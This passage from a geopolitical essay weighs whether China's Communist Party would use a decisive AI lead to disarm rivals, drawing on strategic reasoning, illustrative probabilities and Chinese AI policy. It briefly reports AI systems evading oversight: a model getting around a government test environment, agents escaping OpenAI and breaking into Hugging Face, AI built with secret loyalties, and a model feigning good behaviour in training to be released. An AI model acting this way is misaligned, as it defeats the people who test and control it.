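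His first reason is that people dislike large gambles. Few would stake everything they owned on an even chance of doubling it, and governments rarely risk all their territory to gain a little more. This applies especially to a regime that only wants to survive, because it gains less from dominance and so has to be more certain of success before seeking it. In the earlier calculation, a regime with a 90 percent chance of surviving without dominance and 95 percent with it should accept at most about a 5 percent risk of ruin. A conqueror with the same odds of survival who valued ruling the world three times as much as ruling China could accept about 68 percent.

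AI would not change that attitude, but it might make the gamble nearly certain to succeed if the lead could defeat nuclear deterrence and leaders believed that it could. Bostrom also lists confusion and uncertainty among the reasons for leaving an advantage unused. Better forecasts could reduce both, though leaders would have to rely on a system that had never been tested in war.

The second reason is internal division. Bostrom writes that people who are about to seize power have to fear "being overthrown by some smaller coalition of insiders". An extreme example is Amursana, who rebelled against the Qing just after helping them win. With obedient machines, a leader would have fewer generals and soldiers to fear, but more to fear from whoever controlled the machines. *AI-enabled coups*, a paper from the British research institute Forethought, warns that a few people could gain exclusive access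 to AI able to plan a coup and design weapons. It adds that someone could build secret loyalties into AI systems, which could then pass them on to later generations. For a leader who fears his own colleagues, a huge AI programme is therefore a risk well before it can be used as a weapon, so he might delay it or insist on controlling it himself.

The third reason is the loss of life, expense, and moral and political damage that an attack would bring. A nuclear attack on Soviet cities in the late 1940s would have been an atrocity, and many Americans would have seen it as one. Dialogue Review asks readers to imagine a state that could disarm every other country at the click of a switch, without killing anyone or damaging anything. Most of these harms would then disappear, including much of the moral damage, because a government unwilling to commit mass killing might still be willing to disable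 other countries' missiles harmlessly.

In a guest passage in Grace's guide, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano raises the more basic doubt that new technologies usually spread before anyone can use them to rule the world. A team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else. This is a good reason to doubt that a company could do so alone, but a great power starts from a much stronger position. China produces about a sixth of the world's output, so it would need to become only five times as productive to match all other countries combined, if they stood still.

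Of Bostrom's three reasons, cost is the one a decisive AI advantage would do most to remove. Aversion to gambles would also matter less, because the gamble would be smaller. Internal division might get worse, and a regime that has seen how other dictators fell would take that danger seriously.

### Whether another holder would act differently

If the outcome depends only on fear and cost, it may not matter much that the Party is the one holding the lead. Anthropic takes the opposite view in its May 2026 paper, which describes two scenarios for 2028. In the first, the United States and its allies have tightened chip controls and stopped Chinese labs from distilling their models, which are 12 to 24 months ahead. Democracies set the rules for AI, and Washington gains leverage over Beijing on security and trade. In the second, the United States and its allies have left the loopholes open. Chinese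 models are only a few months behind, the Chinese government has adopted them faster, and cheap Chinese systems have spread through poorer countries.

Anthropic's paper doesn't forecast what the Party would do with a decisive lead, because even its bad scenario is close to parity. Authoritarian rulers have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else, and those people could refuse. The paper's most relevant claim is that powerful AI may remove that limit. Anthropic also says the Party could have used a model like Claude Mythos Preview, which can find and combine software flaws by itself, to break into American infrastructure if a Chinese laboratory had built one first. Anthropic gave the model to selected partners so they could repair their software.

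Three differences between the Party and an elected government support Anthropic's view.

The Party fears the very existence of free societies. An American president may dislike the Chinese system, but hardly any Americans think its existence could bring down the US Constitution. In the invented figures used earlier, the Party gains 8 units from dominance and gives up 3 to achieve it with AI. If foreigners have only a 1 percent chance of ending constitutional government in the United States, Washington would gain at most 1 unit from dominance.

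Elected leaders also expect to leave office alive and free, whereas a Chinese leader who loses power may go to prison and so has more reason to fear losing it. American courts, legislators and newspapers can obstruct a president in ways that nobody in China can obstruct Xi Jinping. Under one-man rule, the decision to use a decisive advantage could depend on the fears of one ageing leader.

One argument that any holder of such a lead would reason alike is that governments fear for their countries as well as their regimes. Suppose Washington saw a 6 percent chance of a catastrophic nuclear war, counted such a war as a loss of 100 units, and believed dominance would cut the chance to 1 percent. Dominance would then be worth 5 units, again more than Washington would lose by seeking it. The American motive would be national security instead of regime security, but other countries would face the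 same veto. Aschenbrenner's plan for an American-led non-proliferation regime rests on much the same reasoning.

Many influential Americans already want a large lead. Katzke and Futerman quote a call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for democracies to use AI "to achieve robust military superiority". Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and a congressional commission's 2024 proposal for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. The policy in Anthropic's first scenario is an attempt by a country only months ahead to keep a rival from catching up. It relies on refusing to sell chips and protecting American models, which is far milder than inspecting or bombing Chinese laboratories.

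American institutions are unlikely to reassure Beijing much. Patell and Guest note that when Google DeepMind's AlphaGo program reached a superhuman level at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. But they also cite several points in the Cold War when the United States designed its nuclear forces to keep the balance stable rather than focusing on the ability to win a war.

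The American record on checks and balances is mixed. Congress approved the use of force against Iraq in October 2002 by 296 votes to 133 in the House and 77 to 23 in the Senate, and most of the public supported the invasion. American governments helped to overthrow the prime minister of Iran in 1953 and the elected president of Guatemala in 1954, partly because they feared communism. But when the Philippine Senate voted in September 1991 to end the lease on a large American naval base at Subic Bay, American forces left the next year, although the United States was at the height of its power and could easily have stayed. The Soviet Union, by contrast, invaded Hungary in 1956 after the Hungarian government announced that it was leaving the Soviet alliance.

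In online debates about the long-term effects of AI, people disagree about whether a Chinese lead would be worse than an American one. Some who prefer an American lead concede that a secure Party might become less repressive, because a government needs to silence critics only while they could threaten it. If its drones could stop any uprising, it might let people say what they liked. Others reply that secure dictatorships have rarely become less repressive, and that free speech is worth little if it can't change anything. Another worry is that a single party would make its own ideas permanent. Open societies have a better record of changing their views on matters like slavery and women's rights, and Taiwan's example suggests that the obstacle to such change in China is the system of government, not the culture.

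Sceptics answer that a particular president and a few companies would hold the advantage, not "democracy", and that someone who has fought hard for power might use AI to keep it. Some add that the Party's obsession with control could make it quicker than Washington to stop an AI that threatened to escape human control. Others doubt this, because a Chinese engineer who saw the danger could safely report it only to superiors, who might not want to hear it.

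Most of this debate is about which country would govern the world better, but a mild ruler might be just as ready to disarm its rivals as a harsh one. The stronger reason to distinguish an American lead from a Chinese one is that American voters can change their minds. In 2006 they elected a Congress hostile to the Iraq war, and in 2008 a president who had opposed it. The troops left in 2011, too late for the Iraqis who had already died. Voters could reconsider a worldwide veto held by Washington at every election, as long as the president still allowed elections he could lose.

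## What the Party's present conduct and AI policy can show

Chinese voters could not reverse a decision by the Party to use a decisive advantage, so foreigners would want to know beforehand what it would decide. The Party's present conduct is the obvious evidence, but it now acts under the threat of war, sanctions and hostile alliances. Its restraint today is therefore evidence of how it would use a decisive advantage only if a Party that was waiting for a safer opportunity to seek global control would behave differently now.

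### The case for a restrained China

Panickssery thinks American fears of Chinese conquest are unfounded, and cites China's single acknowledged overseas base, its single defence treaty, its modest military spending, its compromises over borders and its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. These claims are mostly accurate, but some are much more informative than others.

The base is in Djibouti, on the Horn of Africa. By Panickssery's count, the United States has more than 700 bases abroad. The Chinese figure omits places that Beijing does not call bases. China paid to rebuild Cambodia's Ream naval base, and Chinese warships have been there most of the time since December 2023, although Cambodia denies that the base is Chinese. Journalists have also reported a Chinese outpost in Tajikistan. In the South China Sea, China has built military runways on three artificial islands that it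 considers its own territory. Even with these, China's network is far smaller than the American one.

China's only mutual-defence treaty is with North Korea and dates from 1961. The lack of other such treaties is weak evidence of modest aims, because a state that wanted control might also prefer to avoid obligations to fight for others.

Panickssery puts Chinese military spending at 1.7 percent of output, compared with 2.1 percent for France and 3.4 percent for the United States. The Pentagon estimated in 2024 that China spends 40 to 90 percent more than its official budget, which would be roughly 1.7 to 2.4 percent of output. Even the top of that range is too low for a country preparing for world conquest. But a steady share of a fast-growing economy has paid for the world's largest navy by number of ships, and the Pentagon's count of Chinese nuclear warheads roughly tripled between 2020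 and 2024.

China's border compromises are the most impressive evidence of restraint. In "Regime Insecurity and International Cooperation" (2005), the political scientist Taylor Fravel counted 23 territorial disputes involving China since 1949. China offered substantial compromises in 17 of them and usually accepted less than half of the contested land. Fravel found that Chinese leaders were most willing to compromise when they faced unrest at home, especially in Tibet and Xinjiang, because they needed their neighbours' help to control the frontier. Fear for the regime therefore made China more generous abroad, whereas the argument from regime security predicts the opposite for a Party with a decisive lead. However, a Party that could watch its frontiers with AI might no longer need its neighbours' help.

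Since its first nuclear test in 1964, China has promised never to use nuclear weapons first. No other nuclear power makes so broad a promise. India makes a similar one but reserves the right to answer a chemical or biological attack with nuclear weapons. But for most of that time China had so few warheads that a first strike on a superpower would have been suicidal, so it gave up little by making the promise. The Party could also keep the promise while coercing other countries with cyberattacks, drones and missile defences.

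### Wars, weakness and patience

Panickssery also wrote that China had never attacked a country it did not border. Readers soon found exceptions, such as the admiral Zheng He's attack on a kingdom in Sri Lanka around 1411, but an expedition from six centuries ago is almost no evidence about the Party. A better objection is that a state could conquer much of the world by attacking only its neighbours, since its conquests would give it new ones.

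Under the Party, China has fought American-led forces in Korea (1950–53), India (1962), the Soviet Union (1969) and Vietnam (1979). It left Vietnam within about a month and withdrew from much of the land it had taken from India, so these wars do not look like attempts at conquest. Kissinger's remark that China does not proselytize may be true of the civilisation, but the Party tried to spread communism abroad for three decades. Under Mao, it armed and trained communist rebels in Burma, Malaya and Thailand. It cut back this aid around 1980, when Deng Xiaoping wanted trade and good relations with those countries' governments.

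Taiwan is the clearest case in which the Party held back because of an obstacle rather than because it was content with what it had. The Party was preparing to invade in June 1950 when President Truman sent the US Seventh Fleet into the Taiwan Strait, and it has not attempted an invasion since. Panickssery replies that Taiwan is not an example of ideological meddling overseas, because Beijing sees the dispute as an unfinished civil war. That is a fair reason not to assume the Party wants Brazil as much as it wants Taiwan, but it does not show that the Party would not interfere with Brazil's AI laboratories.

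China's restraint far from home may only reflect weakness. At the end of 2025 it had three aircraft carriers and the United States had eleven. China can't keep a large force supplied in the Caribbean, so its not intervening there is weak evidence that it would stay out if it were stronger.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital money, took this objection further in a reply to the essay. He compared a rising state to an AI that behaves well in training only so that its makers will release it, and cited the maxim "hide your strength, bide your time", usually attributed to Deng. A clever enough state would look peaceful until it was strong, whatever its aims, so its earlier conduct would reveal nothing about them.

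Taken literally, this argument would make every weak country suspect, and it requires successive leaders to hide the same aim for decades. The Party has not hidden its strength very well since Xi took power. It built the artificial islands, and in 2020 its soldiers killed 20 Indian troops in a brawl in the Himalayas. These actions have helped push India and the Philippines closer to the United States. A perfectly patient state would have waited, so the Party is apparently either less cunning than the state Wei Dai imagines or more interested in particular territories than in eventual world power.

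### What restraint is worth as evidence

An example with illustrative numbers can show how far the Party's restraint should change an observer's mind. Suppose the observer starts out thinking that the Party is equally likely to be contented or opportunistic. A contented Party is satisfied with safety at home. An opportunistic Party would expand, out of ambition or fear, if it could do so with little risk or sacrifice.

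While expansion is costly, both would usually hold back. Say that a contented Party does so with probability 0.9 and an opportunistic one with probability 0.7. After the observer sees restraint, the chance that the Party is contented is:

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 56 percent

Restraint under heavy pressure therefore raises the estimate only from 50 to 56 percent. Successive years of restraint should not count as independent evidence, because the same fear of American power may explain them all. Treating ten such years as independent would raise the estimate above 92 percent. If Wei Dai is right and an opportunistic Party would also hold back with probability 0.9, the estimate stays at 50 percent however many years the restraint lasts.

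Restraint is much stronger evidence that the Party is contented when it could easily have used coercion. If a contented Party would hold back in such a case with probability 0.8 and an opportunistic one with probability 0.3, seeing the Party hold back raises the estimated probability that it is contented from 56 to 77 percent. Seeing it use coercion lowers the estimate to 27 percent. One case of restraint and one of coercion would together leave the estimate at about 49 percent.

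### How China treats weak neighbours

China has several neighbours that it could pressure without much danger to itself.

| Place | Why pressure was fairly cheap | What Beijing did |
|---|---|---|
| Tajikistan, 2002 | A poor country recovering from civil war | Settled for about 1,000 of the 28,000 square kilometres it had claimed |
| Mongolia, since 1990 | Sells most of its exports to China | Left its democracy alone, but punished a visit by the Dalai Lama |
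| Nepal, since 2008 | Wants Chinese aid and trade | Got the government to restrict Tibetan exiles |
| Bhutan, since about 2016 | Has fewer than a million people and a tiny army | Built at least 22 villages and settlements on land that Bhutan claims |
| Mischief Reef, 1995 | American forces had left the Philippines in 1992 | Occupied a reef that the Philippines claims |
| Northern Myanmar, 2024–25 | Rebels relied on supplies from China | Closed border crossings until the rebels gave a captured city back to the army |

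Tajikistan and Mongolia are the best evidence for a Party that would be content without global control. Mongolia is a democracy of about 3.5 million people, and more ethnic Mongols live in China than in Mongolia, so its elections could inspire Chinese citizens much as Taiwan's might. After the Dalai Lama visited Mongolia in 2016, China suspended talks on a loan and added fees on Mongolian goods until the Mongolian government said it would not invite him again, but China did not ask Mongolia to stop holding elections.

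Bhutan and Mischief Reef support the description of China as opportunistic. China moved when the other side could not resist, and in the Philippines it did so soon after American troops left. But it took places it already claimed, and it has not used them to choose who governs either country.

Each of these cases carried some danger. Russia has troops in Tajikistan and close ties with Mongolia, while India protects Bhutan and competes for influence in Nepal. China also wanted other neighbours to trust it. An observer who allowed for these facts would give both restraint and aggression less weight than the illustrative figures do.

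The Party also does not fear most of these neighbours. The argument from regime security is that the Party would act against threats if it could do so at low risk, which does not imply that China would seize all of Tajikistan. A real test requires a target that the Party fears and could easily coerce. The Party fears Taiwan and the United States, but attacking either would be dangerous.

In Nepal, Beijing has controlled the Tibetan exiles who have long worried it and left the rest of the country's politics alone. Before the Tibetan unrest of 2008, more than 2,000 Tibetans reached Nepal in a typical year. Tighter policing on both sides of the border has since cut arrivals to a trickle, and Nepalese police often prevent the exiles from celebrating the Dalai Lama's birthday. But when protesters brought down a government friendly to Beijing in September 2025, China did not step in to save it.

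This is more reassuring about direct rule, the fifth step on the scale of control, than about the third and fourth steps. Beijing has insisted on getting its way over narrow targets when it could, and foreign weapons, AI laboratories and critics are targets of this kind.

### Whether the Party is trying to gain a decisive lead

The Party wants China to be strong in AI. A 2017 government plan aimed to make the country a leading world centre of AI innovation by 2030. Yin Hejun, as minister of science and technology, called AI the "largest variable" in the competition between nations. But a government can want to lead an industry without expecting that lead to give it power over every other country.

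Most Chinese AI policy aims to get AI widely used. In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson 2026), Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, says that Xi sees AI as a way to improve a huge number of industries. The government's main programme, "AI+", promotes AI in manufacturing, science and public services, and aims for 90 percent adoption of smart devices and AI agents by 2030. Sheehan says that AI is now the technology Chinese leaders care about most, but that they have not concluded, as many Americans have, that AI development is leading towards machines smarter than people.

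The latest Five-Year Plan, from March 2026, does tell officials to "explore pathways" towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at most tasks. But Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, points out that the plan's summary leaves this goal out, and calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled" (not yet convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything). Many Chinese scientists expect AGI to come slowly, through robots that learn from the physical world. That path would suit a country with many factories and few advanced chips, and Qian suspects that the chip shortage helped make the theory attractive.

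Restraint under pressure is also hard to judge in AI policy. In 2025 private investors put about $286 billion into American AI companies and $12 billion into Chinese ones. Adding a high estimate of Chinese government spending, $56 billion, still leaves the Chinese total at less than a quarter of American private investment. A Party that wanted a decisive lead but lacked the chips and money to pursue it might promote robots and factory software for now, as might a Party that did not want one.

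Its treatment of American chips is more revealing. The US government now lets China buy Nvidia's H200, an advanced chip though not the best, but Chinese companies have ordered few of them. In Reuters' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent attributed this to China's effort to build its own chips, though he thought it was probably many years behind. A government that expected the next two or three years to decide who ruled the world would presumably buy every chip it could. China is accepting slower progress now to protect itself from future sanctions. That fits a Party worried about economic pressure, but also an ambitious one that expects a long race.

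The heads of Chinese laboratories are more ambitious than the official plans. Many want recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little human help. Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), calls it a critical path to AGI, according to *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026). *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Z.ai wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". To jacquesthibs, Chinese companies seem to take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an American think tank, told Thompson that Chinese firms believe in AGI and self-improvement more than most observers think, but see themselves as fast followers.

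Qian warns against relying on what the laboratories announce. MiniMax, which has a reputation for caring only about products, reported in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. A state-backed laboratory in Shanghai built a system that found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days, and the laboratory described the work in terms of the government's adoption targets. China could therefore move towards self-improving AI without any leader publicly ordering a race.

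The opposing view is that the Party has not yet understood what is at stake. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024, in *The Free World Must Prevail* from Situational Awareness, that "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", it would have a clear path to competing. If he is right, today's emphasis on adoption is weak evidence about what the Party will do later. A professor who works on AGI briefed Xi and the Politburo in April 2025, so interest in it has already reached the top. But there is still no public sign that Chinese leaders believe a lead in AI could let them disarm the United States. Sheehan himself doubts that it could, and says that nuclear specialists have a hard time accepting the idea.

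### China's proposals for governing AI

Beijing presents its foreign policy on AI as help for poorer countries. In July 2026, just before a conference in Shanghai, China and its partners founded the World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi then promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years and cooperation centres for groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, according to a Xinhua commentary on his speech. The main benefits to China are probably customers, friendly governments and influence over technical standards. The organisation trains officials and exports weather-warning software, but it is far from having the power to close a laboratory in California.

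Chinese companies also publish many of their best models for anyone to download, which would be a strange policy for a country trying to monopolise the technology. But openness helps those who are behind to win users, and a leader may have less reason to share. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cited a July Reuters report that regulators were considering limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. Such limits could be a first step towards a monopoly, but the United States has also restricted access to powerful AI for ordinary security reasons.

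### Official fears and the Shenzhen meeting

Chinese regulators have warned about uncontrollable AI since at least September 2024. According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a safety framework issued that month warned that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A version issued a year later added that AI's intelligence might make a sudden leap. In May 2026 regulators told the makers of AI agents to get better at detecting and stopping improper behaviour, and to let users keep the final decision. According to Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026), the newest framework warns that AI may improve at an accelerating rate.

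The most striking official warning appeared on 16 November 2026 in *Qiushi*, the Party's leading theory journal. The essay, signed Qing Yuan, says that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that people did not intend and might even threaten human survival. Some Chinese readers take "intelligence explosion" more loosely to mean a burst of progress. Sheehan considers the essay's language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The journal's website republished the passage on 27 November.

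The essay's author wants red lines, early-warning systems and AI that always stays under human control, but he also wants companies to have room to experiment and does not call for a halt to AI development. He suggests that countries build trust by starting with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and public health. He criticises export controls and exclusive clubs, and says that governments should be free to choose their own rules, which is hard to combine with a worldwide veto. But he also argues that the dangers cross borders and that no country can handle them alone, an argument that a more powerful China could use to justify inspecting everyone else.

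Other officials sound less alarmed about extinction. The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), a column by Catherine Thorbecke, notes that the state security minister's September essay on AI did not mention it. China also dismissed American warnings that month as "fearmongering", and a state newspaper called Anthropic's proposal to slow development a Cold War tactic. But in China Daily's *Superintelligence development*, an expert asks what would happen if superintelligence were "super-malevolent", under a headline that recommends going slowly. The Party evidently allows several views in public, so the *Qiushi* essay can't be taken as settled policy.

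Three days after the essay appeared, Xi met President Trump at a summit in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that Xi wanted the two countries to coordinate on the dangers of AI and keep it under human control. Trump said the next day that they would develop "joint guardrails". Bessent told CNBC the two leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should begin without them. Xinhua's account does not mention military decisions. Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026) reported that the dispute over AI chips remained unresolved.

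The agreement would reduce the danger of a machine starting a war by mistake, but it would hardly restrain a deliberate bid for control, because a human in Beijing could still give the order. It also requires nothing that the Party would not want anyway, since a leadership that insists on commanding its own army does not want to hand that command to software, whatever its plans for other countries. Bessent said that the agreement had nothing to do with the competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead.

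### Whether fear of AI would hold the Party back

Victor Shih, a political scientist at the University of California, San Diego, who studies the Chinese elite, thinks the Party's obsession with control would make it wary of very capable AI. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast, he said he expected the Party to place officials in government agencies and private companies to watch for systems that might escape control. The Party has spent decades preventing any army, church or company from rivaling it. An AI that could outthink the Politburo would also be a rival, even if a loyal Chinese company had built it.

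This is a good reason to expect caution at home. In the invented figures used earlier, the Party values staying in power at 100 units, and with AI it would gain 8 units from dominance and lose 3, for a net gain of 5. If building that AI carried a 5 percent chance that the system, or an insider who controlled it, would end the Party's rule, the expected loss would be another 5 units, which would cancel the net gain. Leaders who took Shih's danger seriously might therefore prefer weaker systems that they could supervise.

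But officials may not be able to act on that caution. Thorbecke reports that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, has said Chinese developers may need to move faster. In August, Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a British government test environment. If Party officials sit in every laboratory but the leadership demands rapid progress, some of those officials will be reluctant to report bad news.

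The same fear also gives the Party a reason to control AI in other countries. In July, AI agents that had escaped from OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If a far more capable American system escaped, it could reach Chinese networks as easily as American ones, and neither censorship nor a promise from Washington would reliably stop it. If the Party saw a 6 percent chance that a runaway foreign AI would end its rule, and a worldwide veto could remove that danger, the veto would be worth 6 units more than before. Scher and colleagues proposed their worldwide halt to AI development out of the same fear.

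Which effect is stronger depends on timing. Before the Party has a decisive lead, fear of its own AI gives it a reason not to build the systems that could provide one. Once it has built those systems and still controls them, it has already survived much of that danger, while foreign laboratories may still be about to build their own systems. Suppose fear halves the chance that the Party ever gains such a lead, from 10 to 5 percent, but raises the chance that it would use the lead to impose a veto from 40 to 70 percent. The overall chance of a veto falls from 4 to 3.5 percent, but for a Party that already has the lead, it rises by 30 percentage points.

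A joint agreement would let the Party guard against runaway AI without dominating anyone. The *Qiushi* essay and the Shenzhen meeting suggest that Beijing is at least willing to discuss one. But Beijing is behind in AI, so its willingness now is weak evidence of what it would accept if it were far ahead.

### Evidence that would separate the two descriptions

Some future events would be much more likely under one description of the Party than under the other.

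- **What it does after winning a concession.** If Washington withdrew its forces from South Korea, a contented Party would probably ease its pressure on the region. An opportunistic one would be more likely to produce a new list of demands.
- **How it treats weak critics.** Mongolia or Nepal might one day shelter a large movement of Chinese dissidents. If Beijing asked only for limits on their activities, that would fit its past conduct. An attempt to replace the government would be strong evidence of wider aims.
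- **Where it puts its best chips.** A secret state project that took computing power away from Chinese industry would suggest that leaders expected a decisive lead and wanted one. Continued spending on factories, hospitals and robots would suggest that they did not.
- **Which weapons it builds.** More missile submarines and mobile launchers would help China to survive an attack. Thousands of interceptors, together with sensors able to follow every American submarine, would help it to disarm the United States, though a nervous government might call them defensive.
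- **What limits it accepts when it is ahead.** Both kinds of Party might welcome inspections today, since inspections would slow the Americans as well. Admitting foreign inspectors to Chinese data centres while holding a clear lead would be much better evidence of contentment.

An opportunistic Party could imitate some of this behaviour for a while, such as polite treatment of Nepal, which requires it to give up almost nothing. Giving up a system that could find American submarines would be far more convincing, because the Party would lose the means of dominance. Even that choice would be evidence only about the leaders who made it, and their successors could start building the system again.
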